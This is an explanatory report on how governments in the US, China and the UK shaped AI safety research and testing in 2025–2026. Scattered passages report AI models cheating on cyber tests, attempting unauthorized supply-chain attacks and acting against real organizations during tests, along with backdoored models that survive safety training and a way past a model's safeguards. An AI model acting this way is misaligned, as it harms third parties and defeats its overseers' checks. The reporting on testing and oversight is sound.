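A week later, citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the sources' account. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

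The reported reason was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason, because criminals can use a ranking of models by how well they break into networks to choose one, and can use a report on a flaw in a model's safeguards to get past them before the developer has fixed it. Companies might also refuse to hand over unreleased models if the results could become public. A pause while agencies agree on what to classify would be ordinary caution.

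These arguments justify withholding details, delaying a report until a developer has fixed a flaw, or leaving out a model's name, but not withholding every general finding, such as whether the safeguards on leading American models improved over the year. The order gave agencies until 1 August to set up the classified process, but the government has announced no date for lifting the pause. A year earlier, Lutnick had complained that officials used national security as a cover for censorship.

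Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and agreed that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American AI. But he asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to publish its research.

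Budd's argument was mainly about competition. He wrote that published findings help other researchers and testing groups, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not argue that the public needs to know about dangers in American models. ABC News reported that members of Congress also began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

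### What the institute has published since June

The Associated Press's statement in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, because NIST lists five later publications by the institute.

| Publication | Subject |
|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model from Z.ai, released 16 June 2026 |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute, 23 July | Chinese model from Moonshot AI |
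| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model from Z.ai, released 14 August 2026 |
| Practices for incident readiness and response | How developers should prepare for accidents during training and testing |
| Draft guide on evaluating "uplift", open for comment until 22 February 2027 | How to measure what people can do with a model that they could not do without it |

None of these evaluates an American model. The two guides could help companies and outside testers do better work, but they cover only methods, so the public cannot learn from them what any particular model can do.

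NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with American models. The testers gave each model a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the best models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

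The text of the assessment does not name the American models behind these averages. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so the results do not show how well the safeguards work. In the same assessment, the government reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it gave the public no comparable finding about an American model.

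Some of this difference is justified, because Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot take it back or repair every copy, so businesses need a warning. American companies keep most of their leading models on their own servers, where they can fix flaws quietly. But the institute published Kimi K3's scores four days before the planned release of the weights, so it evidently thought such scores were safe to publish. It could presumably publish similar scores for named American models without helping attackers much.

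The halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested. Every model that NIST lists as the subject of an evaluation since January 2025 is Chinese, including those tested before the June instruction. The last evaluation of an American model on the list was a joint test with the UK institute during Biden's term. Either officials stopped the institute while it was preparing reports on American models, or the instruction confirmed its existing practice.

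In the summer of 2026, the public learned of one CAISI finding about an American model from the company that made it. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, after the Commerce Department briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's new models, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The statement may well be accurate, but a company is unlikely to announce an unfavourable result, and readers could not check this one against a published report.

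### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the rule applies, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order exempts existing laws and documents.

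Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order adds that current systems do much more than imitate human thinking and now help people make discoveries in science and medicine, which is true of the best systems. Trump had asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order mentions no other consultation. The copy Trump posted also had the signatures of six technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

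The executive order defines Super Intelligence using the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including spam filters. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of any law. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

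The new term is a problem for safety researchers because they already use "superintelligence" for still-hypothetical systems that would surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. An official who wants to warn that a company is close to building such a system now has no short way to distinguish it from an ordinary chatbot. Wiley also warns that the terms in federal documents may no longer match those in state laws and international standards.

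NIST acted quickly, and by 30 September it had changed the title of its main AI page to *Super intelligence*, although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework", an older document that the order does not change. By October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its draft guide on uplift is called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and the guide on incidents refers to "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The institute's wording has changed more than its work, since both guides cover ordinary AI safety research subjects.

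Other agencies complied unevenly. In an internal cable, the State Department extended the rule to emails, speeches and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The Pentagon announced a new AI project in the old terms a day after the order, and recent health department press releases showed no sign of the change, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (Newsroom America, 2026). The government website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and not at all by 29 October.

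The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), applied the term retroactively, referring to the Biden administration's "SI policies", according to Inside the Suits.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials were mostly complying by early December, though some pages still mixed the terms. Half of the 12 research projects in one Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same.

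Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", and MIT Technology Review reported concern that the wording could become a test of political loyalty. There is no public report of a federal scientist losing a job or a paper over the wording. The order lets researchers report any result if they use the new name. But a NIST scientist who writes "AI" in a new report is now disobeying the president, which makes disagreement visible.

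### Reporting to the White House

In autumn 2026, officials at the institute were asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press learned of the request from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

No one has produced an example of the altered or muted findings that critics fear. The informality is still a problem, because outsiders cannot see who asked for what. When NIST's director or the commerce secretary changes a report, Congress at least knows whom to question. The institute's acting head is also NIST's director, so there is no full-time director to refuse an improper request.

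Supporters reply that the institute has too little influence where it is. It is a small part of a standards agency inside the Commerce Department, and the June order showed how easily stronger agencies could take over its work. With the president's backing, it might more easily get access to models and make other departments act on its warnings. It might also get more than its $10 million a year, which is very little for a body that tests the products of five of the world's richest companies and developers.

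So far there is little evidence of a gain. Inside the Suits recorded that in October Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force: the heads of national intelligence, the FTC and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's top research official. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department is represented among the four. Trump also asked his council of science advisers, rather than the institute, for a report on AI's risks. A president can request a larger budget for the institute, but Congress decides whether to grant it, and in early November the institute's allocation was still $10 million.

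## Government pressure on AI companies over what counts as safety

The companies that build AI models provide most of the money for AI safety research. A government cannot replace their research directors or cancel their grants, but it can still affect the work because companies turn safety findings into rules for their products. When testers find that a model is unreliable at some task, the company may train the model to refuse that task, or may forbid customers to use the model for it. A government that dislikes the rule can ban the product, stop buying it or restrict its sale. If a company keeps losing business because of its safety findings, its managers have a reason to stop looking for more.

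### China's content rules

In August 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules requiring AI-generated content to conform to "socialist core values". The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, explains how to test for this and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group includes subverting state power, undermining national unity and harming the "national image", along with promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

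A company has to write banks of test questions and update them every month. Evaluators then ask the model a random sample of the questions.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

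In a sample of 300 questions of each kind, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. A company therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss these subjects in a way evaluators accept.

Some of these requirements are ordinary consumer protection. Chatbots reach huge numbers of people, every government restricts some content, and Western developers also test for discrimination and leaks of personal data. But no evidence could settle whether an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre harms the national image. An engineer who follows the standard may have to count a true answer as a safety failure.

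It is unclear how strictly companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that Chinese developers will follow all of it while rushing to release new models.

### How safety methods serve censorship

The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe three stages at which a developer can do this:

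- Before training, the developer can filter the data so that the model never learns the unwanted material.
- After the first round of training, the developer can reward preferred answers and refusals.
- Once the model is in use, the developer can give it hidden instructions or run a separate filter that blocks its answers.

Filtering the training data changes a model most deeply, but it is expensive because the developer has to train the model again. A company can change hidden instructions in minutes for almost no money.

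Ball and Hackemann cite reports of Chinese developers using all three methods. The regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal.

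Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether such refusals follow a political pattern or only reflect general caution. They gave ten models requests that differed only in their setting, which was China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They also refused to help organize people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. The experiment cannot prove that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese models also differ from others in their training data and design.

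Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They also consider the objection that a government has cruder ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models, as China already does. But users may not notice what a filtered model leaves out, whereas they know that a banned model exists.

None of the 31 risks in China's content standard specifically covers help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Chinese researchers do work on both. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing such risks in advanced models, and that September the committee behind the content standard included them in a broader governance framework. The content rules have not prevented this work, but they give companies a stronger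 incentive to test for political content than for these risks.

### The US order on "woke AI"

American officials have also accused safety teams of censorship. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be nonpartisan, and its developer should not deliberately build in political judgments unless users ask for them or can easily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of dogma to avoid.

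In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into contracts. Companies have to supply basic documents about a model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. If a company does not fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance has no numerical pass mark, and companies can sell any model to the public.

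Supporters of the order can point to real failures. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew Vikings, popes and American founders as people of other races, and Google apologized and suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Researchers have also found a more general political lean. David Rozado gave 24 language models 11 political questionnaires in a study published in 2024, and most of the chatbots scored left of centre. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate models' answers to political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in most models.

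These results are good evidence that many models leaned left, but weaker evidence that developers intended it. A questionnaire forces a model to pick from fixed answers, and other researchers have found that models may respond differently when they can answer freely. Ball and Hackemann add that most bias tests cover one country or a narrow set of topics. Asking people to rate a model's responses avoids fixed answers, but an accurate response can seem slanted to someone who disagrees with it.

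The order's reason for covering contracts is sound, since an agency that uses a model to summarize public comments needs one that treats both parties' supporters alike. The objection is that the order is not itself neutral, because it singles out one side's ideas as dogma. This could affect research on discrimination, since a company that finds and corrects a hiring model's bias against women may worry that an official will call the correction DEI. NIST had already caused the same worry when it added "ideological bias" to its partner agreement and removed mention of fairness.

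Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* that Trump's July 2025 order left companies' legal freedom unchanged but made ordinary ethical safeguards politically risky by calling them "woke". The order did not immediately shut out safety-minded companies, however. In August 2025, the government's purchasing agency agreed to supply Anthropic's Claude across all three branches of government.

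### The contract terms Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contracts that ruled out some uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

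Anthropic based both bans partly on its own safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that training and testing had shown the company how Claude behaves and fails. He said that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance work it might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Evidence can settle both claims, but the surveillance ban also rested on a political judgment that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

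In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

The Pentagon had good reason to reject Anthropic's terms. The armed forces answer to an elected president and to Congress, while a software supplier answers to its owners. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told him that officers would need to call the company in real time for an exception to its bans, which would be unworkable in battle. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. On this view, the Pentagon never intended the uses Anthropic feared, and the dispute was about who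 decides how the military uses AI.

That argument justifies choosing another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. But at a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or invoke a law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

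Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and barred every military contractor and supplier from doing any business with it. The government more often gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

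OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the same two principles, although OpenAI had accepted all lawful uses. If Altman was right, the Pentagon could tolerate the principles but objected to letting a supplier enforce them. Gregory argues that such deals push every company to give up its safeguards, because companies that keep them lose business to those that don't.

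### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The first, passed in 2010, concerns the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The second, passed in 2018, refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the one under the 2018 law in the federal appeals court in Washington.

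On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first designation were unlawful retaliation for speech. (Lin had also restored the University of California's research grants.) The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

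Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown. Lin treated this as punishment for criticism, and found that the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new cyber model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but held that it could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticizing its views.

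On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority held that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

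AI safety research gives the judges' concern some support. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when given a hidden cue and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The Pentagon's tests might therefore miss something a supplier had planted. But that is true of every supplier, so singling out Anthropic still depends on trust. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for distrust, but giving critical interviews to the press is not.

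Lin's ruling did not end the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, because the second designation remained in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge to that designation. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the panel's ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

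A presidential memorandum of 6 June 2026 bans unlawful AI surveillance of Americans and lets agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act in ways "inconsistent with" administration policy (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Ending a contract is simpler and much milder than a supply-chain designation, but the phrase "inconsistent with" is broad enough to cover a company's safety limits.

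### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting them and to keep all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

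The government feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks. It had learned of a way around the safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws for attackers. Anthropic answered that the method turned up only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law and based on technical facts.

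This was a security reason that testing could confirm or refute. The evidence of punishment is also much weaker than in the Pentagon case. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes suspicions that the Pentagon dispute contributed, which the administration's allies denied. The White House's reported objection to Collin Burns's past at Anthropic slightly strengthens those suspicions, but neither source cites a document or statement linking the directive to Anthropic's opinions.

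However, the procedure was poor. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted on a tip from another company, before agencies could set up the classified tests that Trump had ordered ten days earlier. The best way to check for equal treatment would have been to try the same method on rival models. If it had revealed the same flaws, the department would have had to restrict those models too or explain why it did not. The department soon lifted the restriction.

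### Effects on the companies' research

The clearest case in which these disputes may have affected safety research involves the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. After Trump's directive in February, the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency and Anthropic had earlier tested together whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and had worked on a filter to detect requests for such help. It is unclear whether the orders covered that project. If they did, a dispute over contract terms interrupted research on a danger that both sides took seriously.

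Lin also found that the government's actions had chilled speech. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic as individuals, because their employers also sell to the government. Anthropic, which funds its safety research partly from revenue, told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

Gregory points out that Anthropic dropped binding commitments from its main safety policy during the dispute. The timing alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, because competition with other developers already gave Anthropic a reason to loosen its policy. Anthropic also kept both bans that the Pentagon wanted removed.

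Anthropic has continued to publish, and in September 2026 it released figures on how much research compute it devotes to safety. But companies that keep publishing may still censor themselves. A useful test would compare what AI companies published on surveillance and autonomous weapons before and after February 2026 with their output on less disputed subjects, much as Rohner and colleagues did for economists. Because there are only a handful of large developers, this comparison could detect a sharp drop but would probably miss a small one.

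## The UK institute and research bases outside the United States

A Conservative government founded Britain's AI testing institute, a Labour government renamed it, and a second Labour prime minister abolished the department it belonged to. The institute dropped some subjects during these changes, but ministers have since promised it more money. It has kept publishing findings about American models since US officials reportedly told their own institute to stop doing so.

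### Survival under three prime ministers

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a £100 million task force on advanced AI. That November, at a summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, the current minister for AI, calls the institute the first body of its kind in the world.

Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. The party's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, so the new government wanted to go further than the old one in regulating AI. In the United States, by contrast, the Republicans won in November 2024 after promising to repeal the executive order on which the American institute was based.

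Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created three years earlier. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) justifies the breakup on the grounds that technology is part of every industry and public service and should not have its own department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which works for the prime minister.

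*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes a consultant who expected to get no work done with the government before September or October because officials were changing departments. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new department. The institute seems to have been disrupted less than most. It published its joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, one day after the Cabinet Office announced the move.

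### What the new name left out

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A few days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not work on freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias.

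Like the later narrowing of the US institute's mandate, dropping a partisan subject may help a small testing body keep every party's support for the rest of its work. The timing suggests that ministers also wanted to please Washington, but the government hoped AI would bring economic growth, so it had its own reasons to drop the cautious-sounding word "safety". In March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell complained that ministers had been moving their language from "safety" to "growth" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

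The Center for AI Policy warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that if the institute studied only harms with a human culprit, it would miss the danger of an AI system failing by itself while running a power grid or water supply. The Center compared this to worrying about who flies an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is airworthy.

Since it was renamed in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether models can copy themselves to other computers, whether they would sabotage safety research and whether monitoring can catch a misbehaving AI agent. It has also studied how chatbots persuade people, flatter them and inform voters, which comes close to the subjects that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, ruled out. But its list of publications since the renaming contains nothing on discrimination by race or sex. Fairness is therefore the main subject the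 institute gave up, and NIST removed the same subject from its partner agreement a month after the renaming.

### A planned cut, then an increase

The institute's research funding was initially set to fall from £66 million in the 2025 budget year to £60 million in each of the next four years, under plans that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025. The department described this as enough to maintain current operations, but it was a 9 percent cut before inflation.

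A year later the government gave the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If it is spread over three years, it will raise the institute's annual budget by about two thirds, to £100 million.

The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory could therefore receive more from the two companies than from taxpayers, which gives it a reason to avoid displeasing them. This conflict of interest is less serious than it would be at the institute, because the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats and will not mainly test the companies' products.

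### Findings about American models

The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, its then director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic let it attack the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping to make biological weapons, and it found dozens of weaknesses. In 2026 it published several results that an American developer would have preferred to keep private.

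| Date in 2026 | Finding | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | An automated attack gets past the strongest available safeguards | Best-defended systems |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 completes a simulated multi-step cyberattack without help | OpenAI |
| 21 July | Models cheat in every one of the institute's tests of cyber capability | Leading models |
| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI |
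| 23 October | An analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack during a test | Anthropic |

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that others will later install. The finding of 28 September includes the model's name, its developer and the direction of the change. The US institute has not published this kind of result about an American model since Trump returned to office. Britain evidently judged that it could release the general finding without helping criminals.

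The October analysis concerned an accident during one of the institute's own cyber tests, in which agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reproduces the institute's disclosure of 4 August, which described harm from agents going beyond their instructions as "a shift in the risk landscape". Narayan told Parliament that ordinary security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this accident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

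The disclosure is better evidence of independence than the findings about American companies, because it embarrassed the institute and the ministers responsible for it. A government that wanted to hide the accident could have called it a security matter. Instead, the institute stopped the tests involved, published a technical report and later explained how it had changed its testing environment.

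A letter the institute's directors sent to Burnham in November is weaker evidence. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks. They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he called for an international agreement on AI. The warning may be right, but it supported his policy, so its publication does not show how he would treat an unwelcome one.

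The letter also carries a risk for the institute. If a prime minister uses its warnings to promote his own programme, his opponents may come to see the institute as his. That view is harder to defend because Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the letter, had earlier advised Sunak on AI.

### What a later government could do

No statute protects the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in 2025 as a directorate of DSIT, a division of the ministry with no separate legal existence. A minister can rename it, merge it, replace its directors or close it without an act of Parliament. Burnham needed only an announcement to move it. Its staff are civil servants, so a minister could also stop them from publishing.

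The budget plan offers little protection against a change of government either. DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the right to move money away from work that was not delivering the expected outcomes. Parliament approves departmental spending each year, and a new government normally sets its own plans.

In November 2024 Kyle said a coming bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The government has not passed such a law. In July 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" and would keep supporting the institute, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. Narayan was firmer in October, promising to legislate "wherever necessary".

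The institute also has no power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and it cannot stop a release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a peer's claim in June 2026 that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch, and that Anthropic released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models beforehand. Anthropic may have fixed the worst flaws between the tests and the launch, but it was not obliged to. The peer wanted the institute to have legal power to delay a launch in such cases.

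British politicians disagree more about regulation than about testing. Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, said in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply common principles to AI and that he opposed a single AI regulator. Another Conservative peer, Lord Fairfax, had called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" in a January debate. Both remarks are recorded on Parallel Parliament, and neither was a statement of party policy. Earl Russell, the Liberal Democrat, wanted a proper AI bill with safety duties. Reform UK promised in 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act, which it regards as censorship. That law governs internet platforms, not the institute's tests of AI models. A Reform government would be more likely to target the institute if it still studied bias and free speech.

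### The network that also changed its name

If a British government turned against the institute, researchers elsewhere would have to continue its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have similar bodies, and that British officials helped to set up several of them. Representatives of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

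The members try to agree on how to test AI models and sometimes run tests together. In July 2025 they published an exercise on AI agents that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Shared methods make it harder for one government to hide a problem, because a second institute can repeat the test and compare the results.

In 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont attributes the new name to a shared commitment to rigorous evidence. By then the British and American institutes, two of the leading members, had dropped "safety" from their own names, so the group's old name no longer fitted them. The new name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, though no public document shows that this was the aim. The members continued their work and met in Seoul in July 2026 to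 discuss good testing practice.

Britain has also continued to work with the US institute since the changes in the United States, and the two tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. But neither has published a joint test of an American model since they tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

### A report that no government can veto

The International AI Safety Report summarizes research on the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned it, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its advisory panel has representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to an update published between the first two editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

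The panel gives only technical feedback, and Bengio has final responsibility for the content, so no government can strike out a sentence. Governments have more control over the reports of the UN's climate panel. They must approve the summary of each major report line by line, and a few of them can delay or soften a finding.

The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine when it came out in February 2026. The refusal did not stop publication. American academics, including researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped write the November 2025 update.

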